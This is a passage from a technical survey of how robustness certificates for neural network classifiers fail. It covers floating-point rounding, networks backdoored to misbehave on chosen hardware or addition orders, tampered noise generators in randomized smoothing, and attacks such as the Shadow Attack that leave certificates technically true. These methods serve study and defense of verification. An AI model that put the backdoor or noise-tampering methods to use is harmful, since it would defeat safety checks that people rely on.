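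Suppose a verifier adds 1, 1 and ω = 2^24 in single precision, using interval arithmetic that rounds outwards. It adds the two 1s first and gets 2, then adds ω and gets ω + 2. Single precision can represent both results exactly, so the interval contains only ω + 2, which is the exact sum. But a system that starts with ω and adds the 1s one at a time rounds back to ω each time, so its result is outside the interval. If the network then subtracts ω, the system computes 0, although the verifier has proved that the result is 2.

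Interval arithmetic is safe if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network. Each interval then contains every value the system can compute from numbers in the previous intervals. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier has to find the order that gives the lowest margin. Sorting the terms does not find it. For example, if ω and three copies of 1.25 are added starting with the largest number, each 1.25 rounds up to 2 and the sum is ω + 6, but starting with the smallest gives ω + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the lowest result is NP-hard in general.

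Using richer shapes than intervals does not solve the problem, because for a sum of constants they behave almost exactly like intervals. ERAN's verifiers DeepPoly and DeepZ also widen their ranges to allow for rounding, but Szász and colleagues prove that DeepZ's allowance can be too small. A system that starts with ω and adds nine 1s one at a time gets ω, because each 1 is lost to rounding. If DeepZ adds the 1s first, it gets a lower limit of about ω + 8 and subtracts only about 4 for rounding, so its range excludes the system's result.

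Murray's limit on rounding error holds whatever order the terms are added in. For these ten numbers, it is roughly the number of terms times 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. This comes to about 10, which is more than the nine units lost. Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that was sound when the order varies, but they wrote before Murray published this method. Murray's method applies to fully connected ReLU networks, as long as the system rounds each operation to the nearest number in the stated format.

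### Networks altered to fail on chosen systems

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues added a backdoor to the handwritten-digit classifier that Zombori and colleagues had used for theirs. One added neuron has inputs that are always 1, so its output is the sum of its weights. The rest of the backdoor checks this sum and, for certain values, shifts every answer to another digit. The trigger depends on the computer, not the image, so the backdoor affects every image or none.

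In the precision network, the neuron computes ω + 1 − ω, which is 0 in one format and 1 in a more precise one. One version was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% accurate in single precision, and another version did the reverse. The accuracy stayed slightly above zero because the shift corrected a few images that the original network misclassified.

Three other networks respond to the order of addition:

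- Order1 adds 1 between large numbers that cancel, and repeats this 15 times. The sum is 0 from left to right, and any other result triggers the backdoor.
- Order2 adds 512 small numbers that total 2, then ω, then −ω. The sum is 2 from left to right, and a result of 0 triggers the backdoor.
- Order3 replaces the small numbers with 512 ones. Very few orders give the result 0 that triggers its backdoor.

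The team ran these networks in eight environments on the same computer, combining two libraries (PyTorch and Flux), a CPU or a GPU, and a batch size of 1 or 10. Accuracy fell to 0.11% in five environments for Order1 and in one for Order2. For Order1, changing only the batch size switched the backdoor on or off in three of the four combinations of library and hardware. No environment triggered Order3.

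The table shows how many of the first 100 test images each verifier certified with an l∞ limit of 0.1. The correct number for every altered network is 0, because some format or order of operations changes the answer.

| Verifier | Original | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | 97 | 97 | 0 | 97 | 97 |
| RefineZono | 97 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
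| RefinePoly | 97 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| DeepPoly | 96 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| DeepZ | 94 | 94 | 0 | 0 | 94 |

Every verifier failed on the precision network and on Order3, certifying about as many images as it did for the original network. MIPVerify and MN-BaB correctly rejected Order1 because their own calculations happened to trigger its backdoor, and Szász and colleagues also attribute the four correct results on Order2 to chance. They ran β-CROWN in both single and double precision, and each time it missed the backdoor meant for the other format.

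The precision results are more serious because that backdoor works in formats people use every day. The Order3 certificates held in all eight environments, but Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still reject the network, since nobody can list every order a complex system might use.

This threat requires an attacker who builds or alters the network and knows something about where it will run. Szász and colleagues acknowledge that the added neuron's weights are easy to notice, but suggest spreading them over several layers, as Zombori and colleagues did.

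*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* describes an attack that does not need enormous weights. Möller and colleagues adjusted the weights of ordinary image classifiers until a single chosen image lay almost exactly on the decision boundary. They then reordered weights or flipped five bits until two graphics cards gave the image different labels. The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time for every pair of cards whose results differed at all, and the median altered model kept 99.8% of its original performance.

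This attack threatens certificates less than the networks of Szász and colleagues do. An image that close to the boundary has a certified radius of almost zero, so a sound verifier would not certify it at any ordinary radius. The attack also weakens as the number of chosen images grows, and its success rate stays above 50% only with four or fewer.

### Differences between systems in unaltered models

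Schlögl and colleagues found that switching systems rarely changes the label of a natural input, although a search can produce inputs whose labels do change. Their conference slides show a picture of clothing that two Intel processors and an AMD processor all label a shirt, with a confidence of about 0.987. After a search alters the picture, the Intel processors still label it a shirt, with confidence 0.5000001, but the AMD processor labels it a coat.

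Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, studied differences between runs on the same graphics card. These can arise because many programs let parallel threads add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. For a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs in double precision, the varying order changed the answer only for points extremely close to the decision boundary. Moving a point 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ away from the boundary was enough to keep the answer the same in 1,000 identical runs. When the team simulated other orders, the point had to move 2.4 × 10⁻⁹.

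Shanmugavelu and colleagues also tested graph neural networks, which classify the items in a network of links. An attacker who can run other programs on the same card can influence the order of addition, so the researchers searched for a matrix multiplication that would make errors more likely. In one test with adversarial inputs, the average number of correct answers out of 500 fell from 316 to 303 while this extra program was running. The researchers give the largest drop as 4.6%, but these averages give 4.1%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the number of correct answers varied between separately trained models, with standard deviations of 9 and 21.

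Those figures measure empirical robust accuracy and do not show that any certificate was false. A certificate can fail in this way only if the exact margin somewhere in the ball is smaller than the difference between systems. Unaltered networks in single precision usually have margins far larger than that, which is consistent with Murray finding no counterexample at standard radii. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) likewise describes numerical differences as harmless when the prediction margin is large.

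### Making the deployed network predictable

One remedy is to make the network run the same way every time. TensorFlow has a setting that always picks the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest. This removes variation between runs but not between machines, because different cards support different algorithms. *TAO* (2025) lists stronger measures, such as libraries with reproducible operations and records of rounding decisions that let another card repeat a calculation exactly, but these slow the computation and take engineering work. Schlögl and colleagues compare this trade-off to one in cryptographic software, where developers accepted slower code to stop attackers from learning secrets from running times.

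Fixed-point arithmetic stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step and adds them as integers, so the order of addition does not affect the result unless a total becomes too large for the format. In 32-bit integers, for example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1 in any order. Rounding still occurs when a program converts the weights or rescales results between layers, but a verifier can include a fixed rounding rule in its calculation.

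Another option is to verify the network for one environment only. Szász and colleagues think a practically sound verifier will need strong assumptions of this kind, because covering every possible environment would take too much computation. The verifier then needs every detail of the calculation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the usual file formats for exchanging networks do not record these details.

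They therefore tested tools that analyse the program code itself. Code can break properties that hold in exact arithmetic. For example, the activation function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x increases, but in single precision it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and 0.93749994 for x = 15.000003. They wrote 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to whole networks, and ran eight software verifiers on them. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest. About one verdict in five was wrong, which is far too many for a certificate, so these tools are not yet practical replacements for neural network verifiers.

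### Certificates after quantization, pruning and fine-tuning

Developers often change a network after certifying it. Quantization replaces its weights, and often its intermediate values, with low-precision numbers so that it runs faster and uses less memory. Pruning removes weights or neurons. Fine-tuning continues training, usually on new data. A certificate applies to one set of weights, so it isn't guaranteed to hold after any of these changes.

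A linear classifier with two inputs shows how rounding weights can invalidate a certificate. Suppose its margin is 0.52x₁ − 0.48x₂ and the input is (1, 0.98). Dividing the margin, 0.0496, by the length of the weight vector gives a certified l2 radius of 0.070. Rounding the weights to one decimal place changes the margin to 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which reduces the input's distance to the boundary to 0.014, a fifth of the certified radius. Accuracy on test images would not reveal this change, because the input still gets the same answer.

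An allowance like Murray's could preserve part of the certificate. The difference between the two weight vectors has length 0.028, so at any point of length r their margins differ by at most 0.028r. Subtracting this bound from the original margin over the whole ball gives a valid radius of 0.0136 for the rounded classifier, close to the true 0.0141. In a deep network, such allowances build up from layer to layer and may become too large for any radius to be certified.

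An attacker can also plant a backdoor that appears only after quantization, as in work by Hong et al. (2021) and Ma et al. (2023) that Möller and colleagues cite. A certificate for the original network would not cover such a backdoor.

Certifying the quantized network directly is safer. According to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), methods for standard networks are not sound for quantized ones, and the quantized problem is harder. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) encode the integer arithmetic as an optimisation problem over whole numbers, which makes their basic method sound and complete. To save time, they also use gradients to search for counterexamples, along with bound propagation. They tested image networks quantized with PyTorch.

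Fine-tuning can change every weight, and the number format doesn't limit the size of the change. A Lipschitz certifier as fast as Murray's can recertify the network quickly. Branch and bound can take minutes for a single input, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse work from the original certification.

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced a way to reuse proofs between inputs of one network. The verifier computes a shape containing every value a middle layer can produce for inputs in a ball around the first input, proves that the whole shape leads to the right answer, and stores the shape. For the next input, it runs the calculation only as far as that layer. If the new shape lies inside the stored one, the proof is complete. In tests with altered image patches and geometric changes such as rotation, up to 95% of proofs were completed this way.

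Ugare et al. (2022) extended the idea to modified networks and called it proof transfer. Quantization may have changed the later layers, so the verifier first has to prove again that the stored shape leads to the right answer. It can then reuse the shape for many inputs to the modified network.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* reuses the branch-and-bound tree from verifying the original network. Each split covers both signs of a neuron's input, so the old tree still covers every case if the weights change but the neurons stay the same. The verifier computes new bounds for the cases at the ends of the tree and splits further only where a bound falls below zero. *MUC-G4* (2025) applies a similar idea to quantized and pruned networks. It records small sets of conditions that contradicted each other in the original proof and uses them to guide the new search. If the original search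 found a counterexample instead, it first looks for one in the same place.

All these methods save time by guiding the verifier's search for a proof. The verifier still has to prove the result for the new weights, so reuse does not make it less sound, but poor guidance can waste time. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) tested proof reuse with 750,000 verification problems on ten MNIST images, all for the same network. With simple intervals, an existing reuse strategy matched 28.7% of the problems to a stored proof and made verification only 1.02 times as fast. A strategy tuned to the network matched 92.0% but made verification only 1.40 times as fast, probably because the verifier still has to compute the earlier layers for every problem.

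## How randomized smoothing certificates fail

Even a correct smoothing program can occasionally issue a false certificate by chance, so errors in the proof, the code or the noise are harder to recognise than errors in a deterministic verifier.

### Exact probabilities and estimated ones

The smoothing theorem uses the exact probability p that the network f gives the winning class on a noisy copy of the input, but a program has to estimate p from samples. Cohen and colleagues wrote two such programs, one that certifies a radius for the smoothed classifier g and one that only predicts g's answer. Each gives a wrong result with probability at most α, which they usually set to 0.001.

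To certify an input, the program needs a lower limit on p, a number that is very unlikely to exceed p. If all n noisy copies get the same class, the program uses α^(1/n) as the limit, because if p equaled that value, all n copies would get that class with probability α. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the limit is 0.99993, which gives a maximum radius of 3.81σ. The table shows how slowly this maximum grows with the number of copies.

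| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

Drawing fewer noisy copies of the input gives smaller radii but does not make false certificates more common. Leaving out the confidence limit makes the method unsound. If 100 copies all get the same label, that label's observed share is 1, and the formula then gives an infinite radius.

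At α = 0.001, a test set of 10,000 inputs should produce at most ten invalid radii on average, meaning radii computed from a limit above the true p. An invalid radius may still be true, because the formula assumes the worst possible network and an actual network may keep its answer somewhat further out.

Hu and colleagues argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing the rate takes significantly more samples. Whether 0.1% is acceptable depends on the application, but the rate can be reduced with only a small loss of radius. Setting α to 10⁻⁷ brings the chance of even one invalid radius among 10,000 inputs down to 0.1%. With 100,000 agreeing copies, this lowers the maximum radius from 3.81σ to 3.60σ, and about 233,000 copies would restore it. Cohen and colleagues also found that α did not affect certified accuracy on ImageNet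 very much. The larger burden is having to run the network tens of thousands of times for each input in the first place.

The stated error rate, α, applies to one run of the certification procedure per input. If α is 0.001 and someone certifies the same input 1,000 times with fresh noise, keeping the largest radius, the chance that at least one run gave an invalid radius can be as high as 63%. A service that issues certificates on request should store its first result for each input and return it for repeat requests, or choose α small enough to allow for them.

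### Abstention and fast predictions

A system in use has to answer quickly, so it draws far fewer noisy copies of the input than the certifier does. The prediction program of Cohen and colleagues counts how many copies are assigned to each class, and abstains if the leading class's margin could be due to chance. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, a class needs at least 67 votes to be returned when all the other votes go to one class.

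On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the program abstained on 12% of images when it drew 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. Predictions from 100 copies were correct 65% of the time and took 0.15 seconds each, while a certificate took 110 seconds.

The certificate is about g, so it does not guarantee that the prediction program will answer. As Cohen and colleagues point out, an attacker can move a certified input to a point where the votes split almost evenly, which makes the program abstain often. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16. If the attacker moves the input by 1.10, the winner's share can fall to Φ(2.33 − 2.20), or 55%. g still gives the same answer, as certified, but a system that draws 100 noisy copies would abstain about 99% of the time, and one that draws 1,000 would abstain more than half the time. With 10,000 copies, it would almost always answer.

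Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a chosen lead. In this example, a 77% share is enough for a 100-copy system to answer about 99% of the time. The winner is certain to keep that share within a radius of 0.5 × (2.33 − 0.74) = 0.79, about a third smaller than the original.

### Noise whose size depends on the input

These errors come from sampling, and more samples reduce them. A group of papers published in 2020 and 2021 contain an error in the proof, which more samples cannot correct.

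Methods that choose σ separately for each input were meant to avoid the drawbacks of using one σ for all inputs. Strong noise can change the answer for inputs close to a decision boundary. Weak noise keeps the certified radius small even for very robust inputs far from a boundary, because the radius can't exceed 3.81σ. With a single σ, certified accuracy therefore drops abruptly to zero at that radius. Strong noise also tends to shrink classes that occupy small enclosed regions, so some classes lose more accuracy than others.

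One remedy is to choose σ separately for each input. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) does this by starting from a common σ and adjusting it in small steps, each in the direction that increases the computed radius. The problem is that a nearby input may get a different σ, so the classifier uses different noise at different points of the certified ball.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Let f answer B for inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, and A for all others. At x = 0 with σ = 1, a noisy copy lands in the B region with probability 0.048, so p is 0.952 and the formula certifies A up to a radius of 1.66. This certificate is correct if σ is 1 everywhere, because even at x = 1, in the middle of the B region, 92% of the noisy copies land outside it and the smoothed classifier g answers A.

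Now suppose the program uses σ = 0.05 at x = 1 because a decision boundary is close. About 95% of the copies stay inside the B region, so the classifier answers B. But x = 1 is at a distance of 1 from an input certified as A within a radius of 1.66. The formula also certifies B at x = 1 with a radius of 0.08, which contradicts the first certificate.

The proof assumes that the noise distributions at x and x′ differ only in position, so it fails when the noise level depends on the input and they also differ in width. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) derives the correct comparison. With equal noise at x and x′, the worst possible network has a flat decision boundary. With less noise at x′, the worst network is wrong inside a ball, and with more noise it is wrong everywhere outside a ball. A ball's probability under Gaussian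 noise has no simple formula, but a program can compute it from the non-central chi-squared distribution, which describes the squared length of a shifted Gaussian vector.

The correct comparison allows σ to vary only slightly when the input has many dimensions. In N dimensions, the length of a noise vector is almost always close to σ√N. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. Reducing σ by 5% lowers the typical length to 26.3, a drop of about four standard deviations. A network could therefore use the length alone to distinguish the two values of σ and give a different output for each. Since the theorem has to hold for every possible network, it can't certify anything when σ differs this much between x and x′, however close the two inputs are.

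Súkeník and colleagues calculated that, for p = 0.999 on CIFAR-10, no certificate is possible if σ at x′ is below 95.3% of its value at x. The limit is 90.8% for MNIST and 99.4% for ImageNet. These limits apply even when x and x′ are almost identical, and certifying a useful radius requires the two values of σ to be even closer.

Súkeník and colleagues conclude that the certificates of Alfarra and colleagues, Eiras et al. (2021) and Chen et al. (2021) were invalid and their results untrustworthy. An unproven radius may still be correct for a particular network, but readers cannot rely on the reported accuracies as guarantees. By contrast, the older certificates of Lecuyer et al. (2019) and Li et al. (2018) were more cautious than necessary but remained valid after Cohen and colleagues proved larger radii for Gaussian noise.

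### Storing past inputs or limiting changes in σ

In a revised version of their paper, Alfarra and colleagues accept that the standard certificate does not apply directly, and add a memory to the classifier so that certified balls with different answers never overlap. The memory stores each input with its answer and certified ball. If a new input falls inside a stored ball with a different answer, the classifier gives the stored answer and shrinks the new ball to fit inside the stored one. If the new input lies outside a stored ball with a different answer but the two balls overlap, the classifier shrinks the new ball until they no longer do.

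The classifier's answer to an input now depends on which inputs it processed earlier, so two copies with different histories can give different answers to the same input. In the one-dimensional case, if the classifier processes x = 0 first, it later has to answer A at x = 1. If it processes x = 1 first, it answers B there and later reduces the certified radius at x = 0 from 1.66 to about 0.92. The memory also grows with use, and the classifier has to compare each new input with everything in it.

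A more serious limitation is that the memory protects an input only after the classifier has processed it. In a typical attack, the system receives only the altered input. If the classifier has not processed x = 0, it still outputs B at x = 1, so the certificate it would have issued at x = 0 does not protect against this attack.

Choosing σ for each input raised certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet, without retraining. Alfarra and colleagues found no overlapping balls with different answers in their tests, so the memory did not change these figures. But the memory contained only test images, which usually lie much further apart than the certified radii, so the lack of conflicting overlaps is weak evidence about the nearby points an attacker would choose.

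Súkeník and colleagues' own repair needs no memory. They choose σ by a rule that limits the change in log σ to at most a constant c per unit of distance. If σ₀ is the value at x, then σ anywhere within distance R of x lies between σ₀·e^(−cR) and σ₀·e^(cR). They proved that checking these two extremes is enough, because intermediate values are never worse. The certified radius is the largest R at which both extremes pass the check.

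Their experiments used rates of 0.01 and 0.02. At 0.01, σ can change by only about 1% over a distance of 1, so dropping from 1 to 0.05, as in the one-dimensional case, would require a distance of about 300. They set σ from the average distance between the input and its 20 nearest training images, because an input far from all others is probably also far from a decision boundary.

On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, this method gave modestly better certified accuracy than a constant σ when the noise was weak (σ of 0.12 or 0.25), but generally worse results when it was stronger. It softened the sudden drop at large radii, but did not significantly change the accuracy on unaltered images or the imbalance between classes. It also has to search the training set for each input, and the calculation is too numerically unstable for images as large as those in ImageNet. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that input-dependent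 noise seems to have limited potential to improve on a constant σ.

### Noise generated by a computer

Even with a constant σ, a computer can only approximate the Gaussian noise that the theorem assumes. Jin and colleagues exploited rounding errors in certified radii, but rounding also affects the noisy copies of the input. Voráček and Hein (2023) address this weakness in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*.

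Rounded noise can produce a false certificate. In single precision, all numbers of size 0.5 or more are multiples of 2⁻²⁴, while smaller numbers can be closer together. Suppose f returns A when its input is a multiple of 2⁻²⁴ and B otherwise, with x = 1 and σ = 0.3. If the noise is smaller than 0.5 in size, the noisy copy is above 0.5, so rounding makes it a multiple of 2⁻²⁴. Noise of size 0.5 or more is already a multiple of 2⁻²⁴, and adding 1 to it gives another multiple. f therefore returns A for all 100,000 noisy copies, and the program certifies a radius of 3.81 × 0.3 = 1.14.

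At x = 0, the noisy copy is the noise itself. If its last digits are evenly distributed, about two thirds of the copies are not multiples of 2⁻²⁴, and the majority vote is B. But x = 0 is at distance 1, inside the certified radius, so the certificate is false. It fails because f can use the last digits to distinguish which input the noise was added to, which would be impossible with exact Gaussian noise.

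An ordinary trained network is unlikely to depend on the last digits of its input, so this example does not suggest that most published smoothing figures are wrong. The example matters when the network comes from an untrusted source. One of smoothing's main attractions is that its theorem holds for any f, which is no longer true when the noise is rounded.

Restricting the inputs and noise to a fixed grid restores the guarantee. The pixels of an 8-bit image are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the program can round the noise to whole numbers and add it with exact integer arithmetic. This gives the same result as adding exact noise and then rounding, which the theorem covers because f may be any function, including one that rounds its input first. The certificate applies only to inputs on the grid, which is enough for digital images. The program still has to draw each rounded value with the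 correct probability.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson showed that someone who controls the random number generator can change certified radii without altering the network or the certifier. Suppose the nearest decision boundary is flat and lies 0.5 from the input, with σ = 0.5. With correct noise, p is Φ(1) = 0.841 and the formula gives a radius of 0.5, the true distance. If the generator secretly returns noise half as large, p rises to Φ(2) = 0.977. The formula still uses σ = 0.5, so the radius doubles to 1.0. Even making the noise just 5% smaller increases the radius by about 5%, which is more than the confidence limit takes off when the program draws 100,000 copies.

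An attacker who knows in advance which noise the prediction program will draw can look for an input that f misclassifies under most of those draws, even though g would classify it correctly. The system should therefore draw fresh noise for each query from a generator that outsiders cannot predict. The user also needs to check the size and distribution of the finished noise, because an attacker can tamper with the step that turns the generator's raw bits into Gaussian noise, and tests of the raw bits would miss this.

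### Guarantees that hold on average

Because sampling takes so much computation, researchers have looked for certificates that need less of it. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's class probabilities. They report that this preserves the formal guarantee, reduces the computation per input nearly tenfold, and gives stronger certified robustness than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The soundness of such a method depends on how accurately the calculation represents the network's behaviour under noise.

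Other researchers accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for speed. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes ProxC, which replaces the certificate with a quick test called a proxy. The system still chooses its answer by a majority vote over 50 noisy copies of the input. The proxy then runs the network on one more noisy copy and approves the answer if the answer's score on that copy exceeds a threshold.

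To set the threshold, the user collects a few hundred unlabelled inputs of the kind that the system will receive and runs the full smoothing certificate on each. An approval counts as an error if the full certificate failed for that input. The user chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate below a limit, which has to be stricter than the final target α because an attacker may alter future inputs. According to the smoothing theorem, an average error rate of at most

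Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

on unaltered inputs cannot rise above α when an attacker moves each input by up to r. For α = 5%, r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 1.6%. The method adds one imaginary error as a safety margin, so a calibration set of 500 inputs may contain up to seven actual errors.

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over inputs. The calibration inputs and one new input are drawn at random from the same source, and an attacker can then move the new input anywhere within distance r. When the proxy is run with fresh noise, the probability that the answer has changed and the proxy still approves it is at most α.

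This is much weaker than the guarantee of ordinary smoothing, which limits the chance of an invalid certificate for every input, even one chosen by an attacker. ProxC's limit does not apply to any particular input or class, and it is an average over possible calibration sets, so a user with an unlucky set may have a higher error rate. In tests on CIFAR-10 with r = 0.25 and 500 calibration inputs, the error rate on unaltered images averaged 1.58%, just under the limit, with a standard deviation between sets of 0.61 percentage points. Many sets must therefore have exceeded the limit.

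A 5% limit applies to false approvals as a share of all inputs, including those that the proxy rejects, so more than 5% of approvals can be wrong. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of its approvals could be false.

The table shows results for ImageNet with r = 0.14, σ = 0.5 and α = 5%. In fallback mode, the system runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input.

| Method | Network runs per image | Images certified or approved | Error limit applies to |
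|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 2,000 | 70.06% | each input |
| ProxC alone | 51 | 56.11% | the average |
| ProxC with fallback | 829 | 72.35% | the average |

ProxC with fallback approved more images than smoothing certified because the proxy approved some that would have failed full certification. These made up 2.29% of all images, or about 4% of the proxy's approvals. Some of them may be robust, since smoothing fails to certify many robust inputs.

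The method saves fewer runs as the radius grows. At r = 0.5, ProxC alone approved 29% of images, compared with 55% for smoothing, and the fallback mode still needed about 1,500 runs per image. At r = 0.75, the limit for unaltered inputs falls below 0.1%. Calibration then needs at least 1,200 inputs, more than Zargarbashi and colleagues used, so the proxy approved nothing.

A variant, ProxC-A, needs only one run of the network because it takes both the answer and the approval from the same noisy copy. Its guarantee covers this randomised answer, which can change from one run to the next, and does not certify a fixed prediction. In an attack test on CIFAR-10, the average rate of false approvals stayed below 5% for both versions, but was 4.86% for ProxC-A at r = 0.

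Zargarbashi and colleagues also compare ProxC with deterministic certificates. At r = 0.14 on ImageNet, ProxC alone approved a correct answer for 48.5% of images. Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt network reached 41.2% certified accuracy with one run per image and a guarantee for each input. The seven-point gap is small given how much the guarantees differ, although the two systems use different networks.

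An average guarantee is least suitable when an attacker can choose which inputs to alter. On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.12, the full certificate did not support about 6% of the proxy's approvals overall, but about 12% for cats and deer and about 4% for ships and horses. An attacker who submits only pictures of cats also breaks the assumption that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set, so the 5% limit no longer applies. Calibrating each class separately would reduce the imbalance between classes but requires more inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend ProxC for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness, or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

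## Attacks that leave the certificate true

An attacker can defeat a certified classifier even when the proof is sound and unaffected by rounding errors. A correct certificate guarantees only that the model gives the same answer for every input in a ball around the one it received. Attackers can exploit users who also assume that the answer is right or that any harmful change must stay inside the ball.

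### Large changes that are hard to see

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which is designed to make a certified classifier mislabel an image and issue a certificate for the wrong label. If the classifier certifies the original image as A with radius r₁ and the altered one as B with radius r₂, and both certificates are true, the certified balls around the two images cannot overlap. The attacker therefore has to move the image by at least r₁ + r₂, using a change that is large in the certificate's norm but hard to see. For example, brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 1% of the scale moves it an l2 distance of 0.01 × √3,072 = 0.55, which is outside a certified radius of 0.5.

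PGD keeps the change to an image below a fixed size. The Shadow Attack drops this limit and instead penalises changes that people would notice. It has separate penalties for large average changes in each colour channel, changes that differ abruptly between neighbouring pixels, and changes that differ between the red, green and blue channels. The result is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas that hardly affects the colours.

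To attack randomized smoothing, the program draws 400 noisy copies of the altered image and adjusts the change over 300 steps to make the network give the copies the same wrong label. The attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. A stricter version, which applies the same change to all three colour channels, succeeded on 98.5%. The table gives the average certified radii.

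| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images get larger radii on average. This is true for CIFAR-10, but not for ImageNet at the two stronger noise levels. To save computation on ImageNet, they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes per image, which may have reduced the radii they achieved.

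They also attacked CROWN-IBP, a training method whose networks get deterministic l∞ certificates from bound propagation. With a limit of 8/255, eight large CIFAR-10 networks certified the correct label for an average of 29% of natural images, and a wrong label for 33% of the attacked ones. With a limit of 2/255 the figures were 46% and 50%. (The paper's text puts the last figure at roughly 15%, which does not match its table of results.)

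These certificates are all true, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge. A revised version of *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) calls the attack technically outside the adversary model but realistic. Its realism depends on whether people overlook the changes. Ghiasi and colleagues show convincing sample images but report no test with human viewers.

### Small changes that alter the right answer

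A certificate can also cover inputs whose correct label has changed. If a change within the certified radius turns a picture of a 3 into a 5, the classifier should change its answer, but the certificate guarantees that it won't. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call such inputs invariance adversarial examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020).

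One study tested an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an l∞ limit of 0.4. This limit is large enough that a white stroke can fade from 1 to 0.6 while the black background rises from 0 to 0.4, which leaves little contrast between them.

For each of 100 test images, their program took training images of other digits, shifted and rotated them slightly, and picked the closest match. It then changed the test image towards this match as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the altered images, which were mixed with unaltered ones. The team counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original.

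By this measure, 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones had become a different digit. The classifier kept the original label for 96% of the automated examples. It agreed with the human labellers on only 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones, and the latter is about as often as random guessing would. The proof of 87% certified accuracy is still correct, but that accuracy is measured against the original images' labels, which assumes that no change within the limit alters the right answer.

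At a limit of 0.3, the success rates fell to 21% for automated examples and 26% for handmade ones. The attack also works in a norm that counts changed pixels, where it altered the digit in 55 of 100 images. Successful attacks changed an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels.

Networks trained to resist larger changes did worse on these examples. When the labellers saw a new digit at a limit of 0.4, an undefended network matched their label 51% of the time, compared with 8% for Binary-ABS, a defended model with an empirical robust accuracy of 60% at that limit. Adding small rotations and shifts during training helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

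Choosing a better radius can't fully solve this problem. Suppose the nearest image that people would label differently from x is at distance 1, while another image at distance 2 has the same label as x. A model robust only up to distance 1 may misclassify the second image, and one robust up to distance 2 must misclassify the first. A perfect measure of distance would place every image with the same label closer than any image with a different one. But anyone with such a measure could classify images perfectly by comparing each one with a single labelled example per class, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding the measure is as hard as solving the original classification task.

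Most published certificates, though, use a radius too small for this to matter much. At the l∞ limit of 0.1 that many MNIST papers use, a white stroke can fade only from 1 to 0.9. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an l2 change of 19, but Cohen and colleagues' figures for smoothing stop at radii of a few units. Much smaller changes could remove a small object. Tramèr and colleagues also cite work in which l∞ changes of 25/255 to CIFAR-10 images reliably fooled people, which is about three times the larger limit in the CROWN-IBP tests.

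### What a certificate shows about an incoming input

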